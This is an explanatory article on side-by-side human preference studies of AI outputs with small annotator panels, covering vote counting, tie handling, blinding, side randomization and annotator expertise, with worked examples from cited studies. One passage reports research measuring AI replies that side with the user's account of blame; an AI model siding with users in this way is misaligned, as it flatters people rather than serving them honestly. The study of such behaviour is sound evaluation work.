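# Side-by-side human preference studies of model outputs with small annotator panels

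## What is a side-by-side preference study with a small panel?

In a side-by-side preference study, people compare two systems' outputs for the same prompt and say which is better. The outputs can be essays, summaries, legal memos, edited videos or anything else people can read or watch. After a few dozen or a few hundred choices, the researchers count how often each system won. The method needs no answer key, so it suits work whose quality is partly a matter of judgement.

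Many of these studies use very few people, often graduate students or researchers. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed how papers at computational linguistics conferences between 2023 and 2025 used people to evaluate long generated texts. It found a median of three annotators. Among the papers that gave a number, 32% had three and 20% had two. Almost a quarter of all the papers gave no number.

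### Terms

An annotator is a person who judges outputs, and a study's annotators form its panel. A small panel has roughly two to ten members. Each annotator sees a pair, which is two outputs for the same prompt shown together, and compares them under a criterion, which is the quality the researchers ask about, such as helpfulness or inspiration. A vote is one annotator's choice on one pair under one criterion.

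An annotator who judges the same pair under two criteria casts two votes, which can differ. In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) had three hired annotators rank language models' summaries of 100 news articles. When the annotators were simply asked which summary they preferred, StableLM beat FlanT5 with 54%. When they had to imagine that they were monitoring the news for important world events, FlanT5 won with 53%.

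In a forced choice, the annotator must pick one of the two outputs. Other studies allow ties, and the researchers have to decide how to count them. *ActReview* (2026), a study of machine-written peer reviews, counts a tie as half a win. In *Timeline-Bench* (2026), professional video editors compared an AI agent's cut of some footage with a reference cut, and every judgement of "no meaningful preference" counts in full towards the agent's rate. The law students and graduate researchers in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) could also mark both responses as bad. That paper defines a strict rate that counts only outright wins and a weighted rate that gives partial credit for ties. Because of these differences, a rate of 60% does not mean the same thing in each study.

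A system's win rate is the share of votes it wins, or the share of pairs it wins when the panel decides each pair by majority. The margin is the win rate minus one half, so a win rate of 60% is a margin of 0.10. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) discards ties and treats the margin as the size of the effect that a study is trying to detect. Small margins need many more votes to detect.

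### One judgement, step by step

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) published the guidelines they gave to annotators who compared long research reports by AI systems.

The annotator sees a research question with two reports below it, labeled "Report 1" and "Report 2". Software has shuffled their order and removed anything that would identify the system behind each. The annotator first notes what the question asks for, including its sub-questions and any required format, then reads each report in full without comparing them. Next, the annotator rereads them side by side and considers whether each one answers the question and how useful, complete, and coherent it is. The annotator then chooses "Prefer Report 1" or "Prefer Report 2", with no option for a tie, and writes one to three sentences about the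 main reason. Lv and colleagues suggest spending 10 to 15 minutes per pair, and they flag any pair that an annotator finishes in under three.

The count records only which report each annotator preferred. An annotator who found Report 2 far better adds one vote for it, and so does an annotator who barely preferred it.

### Why compare instead of scoring?

In a side-by-side study, annotators choose between two answers to the same prompt instead of giving each output a mark, for example from 1 to 10. Marks depend partly on how strict the annotator is and how hard the prompt is, so if two people mark different outputs, their habits get mixed up with the quality of the systems. Direct comparison avoids much of this because the annotator and the prompt are the same for both answers. It also relies on the assumption, stated explicitly by Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) in *Enhancing Human Evaluation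 in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, that people are more reliable when they compare two things than when they evaluate each alone. Recent evidence mostly supports this assumption. For instance, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgmentBench* that practising lawyers recovered an intended order of quality better by comparing than by scoring against a checklist, though much of that advantage was associated with length.

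The idea goes back to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, worked out how to get a measurement from judgements of "more" and "less". The specimens could be weights or shades of grey, but also handwriting or English compositions, which no instrument can measure. Someone who compares the same two specimens several times will not always pick the same one. To explain this, Thurstone assumed that the impression a specimen makes varies between occasions, forming a bell curve around the most common impression. The better specimen wins almost every time when the two are far apart in quality, because their curves barely overlap, but it often loses when they are close. The share of wins therefore gives the distance between them.

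In the simplest version of the law, where all the curves are equally wide and the two impressions do not influence each other, the distance is 1.414 × z, where z is the point on the standard bell curve with the observed share of wins below it. For a win rate of 60%, z is about 0.25, so the two specimens lie about 0.36 standard deviations apart. This gap is small compared with how much a person's impression of a single specimen usually varies. Thurstone later called the law's unit of measurement "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*.

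Thurstone derived the law for one person who repeats the same comparison many times and cannot answer "equal". In a panel, several people each judge a pair once. To extend the law to groups, he had to assume that different people's impressions also form a single bell curve. He thought this assumption was safe unless the group is "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features.

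Researchers who rank AI models now mostly use a close relative, the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. (The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same model for chess in 1929.) It gives each system a positive number, its worth. If A has worth *a* and B has worth *b*, then

P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

With worths of 3 and 2, A should win 3 / (3 + 2) = 60% of the votes. Bradley (1982) explains in *Paired Comparisons* that the model differs from the simplest version of Thurstone's model in the shape of the curve but gives very similar results in practice. With only two systems, it adds nothing to the plain win rate. It becomes useful with three or more, when researchers want to combine the results of many pairings into one ranking.

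Bradley also retells a 1952 example in which two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three different diets, each making five comparisons for every pair of diets. The first taster chose diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. When their votes are added together, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, so they appear about equally appealing. Adding the votes hid a sharp disagreement between the tasters, and in a panel of two, one person with unusual taste supplies half the data.

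### What the studies are for

The most familiar use is to find out which of two systems does better on an open-ended task, such as conversation, where there is no correct answer that a program could check. In *G-Long* (2026), a paper about memory for dialogue systems, three graduate-level researchers compared conversations for fluency, engagement and coherence, and had to choose a winner each time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, used the same basic format on a much larger scale. Professionals from 44 occupations compared work by AI models with work by human experts on tasks such as legal briefs and spreadsheets.

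Votes can also be training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect many votes, train a model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward when they train a language model. Lv and colleagues used votes to train a model to write scoring guides that would rank pairs of reports in the same order as human annotators did. Their 16 annotators, all with at least a master's degree, compared two reports for each of over 5,000 research questions. At least three annotators judged every pair, and the majority decided which report counted as better. A project like this uses the individual labels rather than the overall result, so a wrong label does harm even when the errors cancel out in the average.

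Researchers also use small panels to check a model judge, which is a language model that compares or scores outputs in place of people. Model judges are fast and cheap, so researchers use them for most of the pairs and have a panel vote on a sample. *PADMÉ* (2026) had three software engineers and three computer science researchers work in two panels of three, and each panel judged 75 pairs of trajectories, which are records of the steps an AI agent took on a task. In *ActReview*, two graduate-level annotators judged 200 comparisons under the same rules as the model judge. A natural way to assess a model judge is to compare its agreement with people to how often people agree with one another. Patwardhan and colleagues reported that their automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

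### Why panels stay small

Reading takes time, and people who can judge difficult work are expensive. At the 10 to 15 minutes per pair that Lv and colleagues suggest, three annotators who each judge 30 pairs need 15 to 22.5 hours in total, and a fourth adds 5 to 7.5. Yang and colleagues valued some of their lawyers' time at $125 an hour and others' at $1,000. At those rates, the 90 votes from three annotators would cost between about $1,900 and $22,500. Comparisons in *GDPval* took far longer, over an hour each on average, and Patwardhan and colleagues list cost among the limitations of their method.

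Suitable annotators are scarce, so money alone does not solve the problem. *GDPval* required experts to have at least four years in the occupation and to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. A university group rarely has the means for that, but it does have graduate students who know the field and will read a long text to the end. If researchers instead gave short excerpts to a larger crowd, nobody would see whether the whole text is coherent. *G-Long* gives this as its reason for preferring a few thorough judgements to many shallow ones.

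### A running example

The study below is invented so that the arithmetic is easy to check by hand, but its layout is realistic. For example, in *Internalizing Academic Writing Workflows for Introduction Generation via Struct-Aware Policy Learning* (2026), three evaluators compared two systems' introductions for 30 research papers.

Here, three graduate annotators judge 30 pairs of essay outlines. Each pair has one outline from system A and one from system B, both for the same essay prompt. Every annotator judges every pair, which makes this a crossed design, and every judgement is a forced choice. On helpfulness, the votes come out like this:

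| Split of the three votes | Pairs | Votes for A | Votes for B | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 for A | 9 | 27 | 0 | A |
| 2–1 for A | 9 | 18 | 9 | A |
| 2–1 for B | 9 | 9 | 18 | B |
| 3–0 for B | 3 | 0 | 9 | B |
| Total | 30 | 54 | 36 | A in 18, B in 12 |

System A wins 54 of 90 votes and 18 of 30 majorities. Both win rates are 60%, and the margin is 0.10.

The two rates can differ. If A had won 27 pairs by 2–1 and lost the other three by 3–0, it would still have 54 votes, or 60%, but it would have won 90% of the majorities. Even when both rates are 60%, the amount of agreement among annotators can vary widely. Both rates would also be 60% if the panel had been unanimous on every pair, 18 times for A and 12 times for B. In the running example, the annotators are unanimous on only 12 of the 30 pairs.

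A paper about this study would probably report that "A was preferred 60% of the time". That result doesn't establish that A is better at helping people write essays, though many readers would take it that way. The votes came from three people, each with their own idea of what "helpful" means, and they saw outlines rather than finished essays. They might have disagreed for good reasons or been close to guessing.

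## How is such a study set up and scored?

Annotators may vote for a system for reasons unrelated to quality, such as recognising a model they like or favouring whichever output appears on the left. Most of the design of a side-by-side study is meant to keep these biases from helping one system more than the other. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) described the steps of one small-panel study in detail in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*. They trained a language model to write research proposals, then compared its proposals with ones the same model wrote before this training and with ones derived from published papers.

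### Choosing prompts and preparing outputs

Researchers should pick the prompts before they see the outputs, because otherwise they can easily end up keeping the prompts on which their own system did well. Wang and colleagues started with a test set of 819 research questions, applied a quality filter that kept 35% of them, and sampled 60 from those. They fixed the mix at 42 questions about language and 18 about vision or multimodal systems so that one topic could not fill the sample by chance. The test questions came from 2025 papers and the training material from 2024 papers, so the trained model could not win by reproducing a paper it had trained on. The result holds only for the kind of question that passes the filter.

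The researchers made two pairs of outputs for each question, one for each alternative, which gave 120 pairs. Both models wrote at the same temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Every proposal had the same five sections, from research question to experiment details. Software removed the trained model's written reasoning so that annotators saw only the final text.

Published papers look nothing like a model's proposals, and annotators would have spotted them at once, so Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the human-written papers as proposals in the five-section format. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the annotators judged GPT-4.1's version of a finished paper rather than a proposal that a researcher wrote before doing the work.

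Length can also reveal which system wrote a text, or make the text look more thorough than it is. In this study the average lengths were close, at 438 words for the trained model, 460 for the human-derived proposals and 510 for the untrained model. If annotators preferred longer texts, the trained model would have been at a slight disadvantage.

The researchers left out any pair in which a proposal lacked one of the five sections. This keeps annotators from voting on formatting failures, but if one system drops sections more often than the other, the exclusion also removes that system's worst work. In *RESEARCHTOWN*, a simulator of a research community, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2025) standardise much more heavily, reducing papers to short bullet-point summaries that software can compare part by part. The more a study standardises its outputs, the less it can show about the texts users would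 actually get.

### Hiding the systems and shuffling the sides

Annotators who know which system wrote which output may vote for the one they expect to be better. Wang and colleagues labelled the texts "Proposal A" and "Proposal B" and did not tell annotators whether a person or a model had written each one. Even without names, someone who uses a model every day may recognize its style.

The researchers also drew the sides at random for each pair. Otherwise, position alone could produce the 60% in the running example. Suppose systems A and B are equally good. In 72 of the 90 votes the annotators have a preference, and they split evenly, 36 to 36. In the other 18 they cannot decide and choose the left-hand outline. If A is always on the left, it gets 36 + 18 = 54 votes, or 60%. With random sides, about half of the 18 undecided votes would go to B.

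Randomizing the order of each pair separately can still give an uneven split. With 30 pairs, A will often appear on the left 12 or 18 times. A small study can avoid this by putting A on the left in exactly 15 pairs and choosing those pairs at random. In a crossed design, it can also show the same pair in opposite orders to different annotators.

How much annotators favour one side depends on the task. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score up to four translations on one screen, and found very little difference between scores at different positions. They shuffled the positions anyway, and there is no good reason to skip this step because it takes no extra effort.

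### Training the annotators

If annotators understand the task differently, some of their disagreement is about the instructions rather than the outputs. Zouhar and colleagues improved an older scoring method by adding clearer guidelines, an interactive tutorial and a scale with a description for each range of scores. The average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points out of 100, while the time per passage rose from 151 to 167 seconds. Because they made all the changes at once, the test does not show which ones helped.

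Examples can also set a common standard. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, showed experts reference paintings for each level of the scale before asking them to judge Chinese paintings. The references came from outside the study's 150 paintings, so the experts didn't see any of the answers in advance.

Annotators can also calibrate by judging a few practice pairs, explaining their choices to one another and agreeing on what the criterion covers. This clears up misunderstandings, but the panel may pick up a shared habit, such as preferring outlines with more headings. High agreement would then show that the annotators follow the same rule, even if the rule is a poor one.

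If annotators discuss the study's own pairs, any agreement figure should come from the votes they cast before they talked. In the running example, the three annotators are unanimous on 12 of 30 pairs. Suppose they discuss the 18 split pairs and the outvoted annotator gives in each time, making all 30 unanimous. System A wins 18 of the 30 pairs, with 54 of the 90 votes, so its win rate is still 60%. Agreement has gone from poor to perfect without anyone learning anything new about A and B. On the pairs they discussed, the final votes are no longer three independent opinions, because one is a response to the other two. The most talkative or senior annotator may also have decided several pairs alone. Discussion can still be a sensible way to reach a final label.

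### Assigning the pairs

A crossed design like the running example lets researchers compare all the annotators on the same material, but the workload is heavy. Even at five minutes a pair, 120 pairs would take each person ten hours, and annotators skim when they get tired.

Wang and colleagues split their 120 pairs into four batches of 30 and gave each batch to three graduate students who had reviewed for conferences and who judged it independently. There were 11 students for 12 places, so one must have judged two batches. Each batch had 15 comparisons with the human-derived proposals and 15 with the untrained model. If one batch had held only comparisons with the human-derived proposals, a harsh trio could have made those proposals look better or worse than they were. But because the four trios judged different pairs, it is hard to tell whether differences in their results came from the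 people or the proposals.

### Forced choice, ties and degrees of preference

A forced choice gets a usable vote from every annotator on every pair, but annotators with no preference have to guess, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. A tie option lets them record that they have no preference. For each pair, Wang and colleagues asked annotators which proposal was sounder, which was more exciting, and which they would take forward if only one could become a serious project. Annotators could answer each question with A, B or tie.

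Ties are a problem because annotators use them differently. Among the 15 painting experts in Zhao and colleagues' study, one never declared a tie, while another did so in 25.7% of comparisons. Experts who declared more ties also tended to agree less with the consensus, which suggests that they sometimes declared a tie when their colleagues could see a difference.

In a graded format, annotators also judge how much better the preferred output is. In the translation study by Song and colleagues, annotators could call one translation "better" or "much better", or the two about the same. A worse translation received one penalty point and a much worse one received two. Grading keeps information that a plain vote loses, but an annotator who always says "much better" has as much influence as two colleagues who never do, a problem that comparison was supposed to remove.

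### Is comparing better than scoring one output at a time?

In three recent studies, the same people judged some material one item at a time and some side by side. The results favour side-by-side judging, but by less than its popularity suggests.

Song and colleagues worked with professional translators and machine translations from 2023, using 377 passages from Chinese to English and 104 from English to German. They chose pairs of systems of similar quality, which are hard to tell apart. The same three annotators judged each translation in three formats. In the first, they marked errors in one translation at a time. In the second, they marked errors in two translations side by side. In the third, they only said which of the two was better, using the graded scale. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

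| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| One translation, marking errors | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Two translations, marking errors | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Two translations, choosing the better | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Seeing two translations while marking errors helped, especially for German. Choosing the better translation, as most preference studies ask annotators to do, barely helped. The clearest gain was in consistency. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, annotators marked it consistently in 27% of cases if they saw the translations separately and in 68% if they saw them together. Choosing also cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, and all three formats produced the same winner in nine of the ten pairs of systems. One weakness is that the single-translation judgements date from 2023 and the others from 2024,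 so the annotators had an extra year of practice before the side-by-side work.

Zhao and colleagues found a larger advantage for direct comparison. For each of three types of painting, five experts judged 50 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5. After two days of rest, they compared 612 pairs of each type. To measure agreement, the researchers turned each expert's judgements into a ranking and calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. They also converted the ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs, so that both formats had the same three possible answers. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared directly and on 28.7% when the choices were derived from their ratings.

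The experts also used the rating scale differently from one another. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. One weakness of the study is that the experts always rated the paintings first, so they already knew every painting when they compared them. Zhao and colleagues accept that this familiarity may have affected the results. The comparisons also took about 108 hours of expert time, while the ratings took about 7.

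That difference in effort comes from ranking 50 items against one another and does not apply to a study of two systems. With 30 prompts, such a study needs either 30 comparisons or 60 separate scores, and the comparisons may well be quicker because the annotator reads each prompt only once.

In the most careful test of side-by-side reading, Zouhar and colleagues showed annotators one, two, three or four translations on the screen and randomized the order of these conditions. The annotators gave each translation its own score from 0 to 100 and marked its errors. Nine machine systems and one person had translated the 97 passages from English into Japanese.

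| Translations on screen | Seconds per passage | Gap between two annotators | Gap between an annotator's own two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

Showing three translations at a time worked best overall, and Zouhar and colleagues recommend it. Compared with showing one, showing two, as nearly every preference study does, saved almost 30% of the time, but annotators contradicted themselves more often. They also marked fewer errors (1.3 per passage against 1.9), so some of the time saving may have come from less thorough work. A translation scored slightly lower, by about half a point on average, when a stronger one was on the screen. The annotators gave scores rather than choosing a winner, so this does not directly test preference votes, but it is a reason to doubt that showing two texts side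 by side makes judgements more reliable by itself.

Unlike scores, preference votes don't show whether either output was good enough, so a system can win every pair and still produce poor work. Zhao and colleagues therefore used both kinds of data. They used comparisons to order the paintings, and the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on to place that order on a scale from 1 to 5. A small study can do something similar by asking, after each vote, whether the preferred output would be acceptable.

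### Repeated pairs and identical pairs

With no answer key, researchers cannot identify careless annotators by counting their mistakes. One way to check for carelessness is to show an annotator the same pair twice and see whether the answers match. Zhao and colleagues repeated 30 pairs for each expert, with at least ten others in between, and the experts gave the same answer between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time. In a forced choice between two outputs, someone who guesses will match their earlier answer half the time on average, so these rates should be compared with a baseline of 50%.

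When a pair is shown a second time, swapping the sides is better because it reveals annotators who always pick the left-hand output. They would look perfectly consistent if the sides stayed the same, but they contradict themselves every time the sides are swapped.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had eight annotators rate how similar two AI responses were from 1 to 5, rather than vote for a winner. They rated overall similarity first, and later rated meaning and form separately. Some pairs were repeated in reversed order, giving 24 repeated judgements of each kind. The annotators gave the same rating in 16 cases for overall similarity, 19 for meaning and 18 for form, and no rating moved by more than one point. Even attentive people therefore changed their answer in a fifth to a third of cases. In a preference study, a shift that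 small can reverse a close vote.

Qiu and colleagues also included catch items, questions with an obvious answer. These were pairs of identical responses, which should get the highest similarity rating. Annotators gave that rating in 46 of 48 judgements and were one point off in the other two. This shows that they were paying attention, but someone can notice that two texts are identical without being able to judge which of two different texts is better.

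Pairs of identical outputs can serve as a check on annotators. If annotators can choose a tie, that is the right answer. If they must pick a side, there is no right answer, but their votes should split about evenly between left and right, and a strong lean reveals a side bias. A pair in which one output is deliberately damaged, for example by shuffling its paragraphs, is a more demanding check.

Researchers should decide beforehand how to handle an unreliable annotator. Song and colleagues excluded the passages judged by one annotator who marked far more errors than the others, which cut their Chinese-to-English material from 377 passages to 220. Dropping one person from a panel of three removes a third of the votes, and a researcher who has already seen the results can choose whom to drop based on them.

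### From votes to a result

Wang and colleagues took the majority of the three votes on each pair. If the votes were one for A, one for B and one tie, they recorded a tie. A tie in their results can therefore mean that annotators found the proposals equal or that all three disagreed. They counted each tie as half a win. The table shows the trained model's win rate, with an added column for the rate when ties are dropped.

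| Opponent and criterion | Wins | Ties | Losses | Ties as half a win | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-derived, soundness | 21 | 11 | 28 | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| Human-derived, excitement | 20 | 18 | 22 | 48.3% | 47.6% |
| Human-derived, overall | 25 | 10 | 25 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Untrained model, soundness | 29 | 7 | 24 | 54.2% | 54.7% |
| Untrained model, excitement | 30 | 10 | 20 | 58.3% | 60.0% |
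| Untrained model, overall | 31 | 3 | 26 | 54.2% | 54.4% |

The two ways of handling ties always name the same winner. With *w* wins, *l* losses and *t* ties, the margins are

ties as half a win: (*w* − *l*) / 2(*w* + *l* + *t*)

ties dropped: (*w* − *l*) / 2(*w* + *l*)

Only the second formula leaves *t* out of the denominator, so dropping ties makes any lead look bigger. For excitement against the untrained model, dropping ties raises the margin from 0.083 to 0.10 but leaves 50 pairs instead of 60.

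Other rules for counting ties can change the result. On excitement against the human-derived proposals, the trained model won 20 pairs, tied 18 and lost 22. If every tie counted as a win for the model, as in *Timeline-Bench*, its rate would be 38 of 60, or 63.3%. If only outright wins counted, it would be 33.3%. Both figures are legitimate if the paper explains them. The first is the share of pairs in which the model did at least as well as its opponent, so 50% no longer means that the two are equal, and a reader who sees only "63%" would wrongly think that the model had won more pairs than it lost.

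Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that the human evaluation "corroborates improved proposal quality". The trained model did beat the untrained one on all three criteria. But the researchers also calculated a 95% confidence interval for each win rate, a range of true rates that would fit the data reasonably well, and all six intervals include 50%. The widest lead, 58.3% for excitement, has an interval from 45.7% to 69.9%. The study is well designed and openly reported, but its results are compatible with no improvement. Annotators were unanimous on only 27% to 32% of the pairs against the untrained model and 7% to 12% of those against the human-derived proposals.

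The choice between counting individual votes and counting majorities also matters. *Internalizing Academic Writing Workflows for Introduction Generation via Struct-Aware Policy Learning* includes every vote from its human evaluation, so readers can count either way. For each of the 30 papers, three evaluators read the abstract and chose between two introductions, one by a model trained with StructPO and one by GPT-5.1. The evaluators did not see the models' names and could not choose a tie, and the side on which each introduction appeared was random.

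| Split of the three votes | Papers | Votes for StructPO | Votes for GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 for StructPO | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 2–1 for StructPO | 11 | 22 | 11 |
| 2–1 for GPT-5.1 | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| 3–0 for GPT-5.1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 50 | 40 |

StructPO won 55.6% of the votes and 53.3% of the papers (16 to 14). Its vote share is higher because five of its wins were unanimous, compared with one of GPT-5.1's.

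The majority result is also easier to overturn than the vote share. If one vote had changed on each of two papers that StructPO won 2–1, GPT-5.1 would have won 16 papers to 14. Six votes would have had to change to give GPT-5.1 a majority of all votes. The vote share is still less reliable than 90 separate opinions would be, because the three votes on each paper are about the same two texts.

The full table also shows how the annotators differed, which neither total does. The first and third annotators each preferred StructPO on 18 of the 30 papers. The second preferred it on only 14, so GPT-5.1 would have come out ahead if that person had done the study alone.

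## Who should the annotators be?

The result of a small study depends heavily on who the researchers recruit. Papers often describe the panel as "graduate-level annotators" or "domain experts", terms that can cover people with very different knowledge.

### What "graduate-level" can mean

An annotator may have a postgraduate degree in any subject, training in the subject of the text, or experience in judging texts of that kind. Someone with one of these may lack the others. A chemist with a doctorate may know nothing about tax law, and a newspaper editor without a postgraduate degree may be an excellent judge of essays.

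For *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) recruited ten annotators with "graduate-level education in STEM fields" to help test how a language model's answers change when the user forbids something trivial, such as commas. The annotators saw the normal and restricted answers side by side and scored both from 1 to 10 on six qualities. The 40 prompts ranged from explanations and practical advice to technical questions. The description of the recruitment does not mention matching annotators' fields to the prompts, so readers know only that the annotators had studied a STEM subject at graduate level.

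The annotators' field of expertise hardly matters for most of this study. Scores for comprehensiveness fell by between 17% and 47%, depending on the model, and a careful reader can notice that an answer has lost much of its content without being an expert in the subject. But factual correctness was also one of the six qualities, and an engineer reading outside their field may miss the same mistakes as anyone else.

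Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, hired 309 people with a master's degree or doctorate to score student essays about blockchain, carbon capture and gene editing. They acknowledge that these graders may have had limited expertise in these topics, and give this as one reason for adding scores from a language model. They also asked each grader to rate their familiarity with the three topics, which takes little time and would be just as useful in a side-by-side study.

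Annotators' qualifications can vary even within one paper. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, had graduate students and people with graduate degrees write solutions to moral dilemmas, and "graduate-level philosophy specialists" assess the ethics of the solutions. They also hired 61 annotators from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Of these, 21 had a master's degree and five a doctorate, so another paper could have described 43% of them as graduate-level annotators.

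Other researchers set requirements closer to the task. Si, Yang and Hashimoto required the people who reviewed research ideas in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) to have published at least one paper at a major AI venue. The students who compared research proposals for Wang and colleagues had reviewed for conferences, so they had experience of judging as well as knowledge of the field. *Ideation Arena* (2026), a study of machine-written research ideas, ran separate pilots in biology and physics with four domain experts each. Matching annotators to subjects in this way multiplies the number of people a study needs.

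A paper can adequately describe its annotators in one sentence, for example: "The annotators were three doctoral students in education, each of whom had marked at least 50 undergraduate essays."

### Experts and lay readers can pick different winners

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) gives the clearest recent comparison of annotator groups. Writers from leading US creative writing programmes and AI models each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of a famous author. In one condition the models worked from instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers had first trained a model further (fine-tuned it) on the author's complete works. Two groups, 28 people with Master of Fine Arts (MFA) training in writing and 516 college-educated people from Prolific, then made blind forced choices between a human excerpt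 and an AI excerpt.

The paper mainly reports odds ratios, which can make a preference look stronger than it is. If the AI excerpt wins a share *p* of the votes, the odds of choosing it are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the odds of choosing the human excerpt are the reverse, (1 − *p*) / *p*. Dividing one by the other gives

odds ratio = (*p* / (1 − *p*))²

The MFA group's odds ratio for the writing quality of prompted AI was 0.13, which Chakrabarty and colleagues describe as roughly an eight-fold preference for human writing. The formula converts this to an AI win rate of about 27%. The table gives all the results as AI win rates, using the paper's own figures for fine-tuned AI and conversions from its odds ratios for prompted AI.

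| AI excerpts and criterion | MFA-trained annotators | College-educated annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, faithfulness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, faithfulness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned, writing quality | 58% | 70% |

When the two groups judged the quality of prompted AI output, one preferred the AI and the other preferred the alternative. After fine-tuning, both preferred the AI, the lay group by a wider margin. The models date from 2024, so the win rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the gap between the groups shows that the choice of panel can change the result.

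Part of the gap seems to come from what each group notices. The MFA group tended to reject excerpts that detection software identified as machine-written, while the lay group hardly reacted to the same signs. Stylistic features, above all the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of this effect among the MFA group. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), lay judges mainly judged flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that one text was "easier to follow", which is a reasonable criterion even if a novelist would put another first.

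The MFA-trained annotators had also written the human excerpts. They never judged their own, but they were comparing their peers' work with a model's, and people from similar programmes may share a taste for a certain kind of prose.

The choice of panel alone could change which system wins a study like the running example. Suppose three annotators with the two groups' tastes each compare 30 pairs on writing quality, where A is the prompted AI. A panel of three MFA-trained writers would give A about 24 of the 90 votes. With two writers and one lay reader, A would get about 33, with one writer and two lay readers about 42, and with three lay readers about 51, a majority.

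Combining datasets can hide differences between expert and crowd preferences. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) built a benchmark of 4,729 pairs of texts to test how well models judge writing. Experts made the choices in four of its five source datasets, and a crowd made them in the fifth, which supplies 41% of the pairs. The researchers wanted to represent both perspectives, but a model's overall accuracy on the benchmark mixes its agreement with experts and its agreement with the crowd. Reporting the two separately is more informative.

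### What experts notice and what they prefer

The usual argument for experts is that they see problems other people miss. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI replies to Reddit posts about personal troubles. Each post received an ordinary reply, one in the role of a friend and one in the role of a therapist. Two annotators from a university counselling programme and 94 US adults recruited online checked replies for the same nine behaviours. Three of these involved siding with the user, such as agreeing with their account of who was to blame.

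The two experts agreed on 30 instances of siding with the user. By majority vote, the lay annotators caught 18 of these (60%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%), compared with 86% of the instances of comfort. They had instructions on what to look for, so a clearer question alone does not make up for missing training.

The lay annotators also rated the three kinds of reply about equally helpful, at 2.73, 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Yet according to the study's larger analysis, which used model judges, the friend's replies sided with users more often and the therapist's less often. A panel of ordinary users asked only about helpfulness would probably have missed this difference.

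The evidence that the experts were better annotators has limits. The experts agreed with each other least on the behaviours that lay annotators missed. Chi and colleagues also point out that siding with someone can be the right response if another person has treated them badly. Only the lay annotators rated helpfulness, so the study doesn't show which reply the experts would have preferred. It supports using experts to find a specific behaviour, which is a narrower job than choosing the better reply.

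Experts also disagree about what matters. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, hired five annotators, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, to rank long AI-written research reports. One annotator preferred reports mostly for their relevance and completeness, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats such disagreement as something to study instead of noise to remove. In a panel of three, replacing an annotator who checks citations with one who doesn't can change which system wins.

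### How close the expertise should be

Hwang and colleagues also compared annotators working near their field with those working at its centre. In the near-expert condition, four computer scientists chose existing questions close to their own expertise, giving 20 questions and 60 pairs. In the deep-expert condition, all five annotators wrote new questions about topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, giving 25 questions and 75 pairs.

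A model judge's overall score matched the annotators' preferences on 39 of 60 pairs (65.0%) in the near-expert condition and 43 of 75 (57.3%) in the deep-expert condition. The researchers conclude that model judges behave more like general researchers than like specialists. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. With so few pairs, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The two conditions also used different questions, and one of the AI systems had been replaced.

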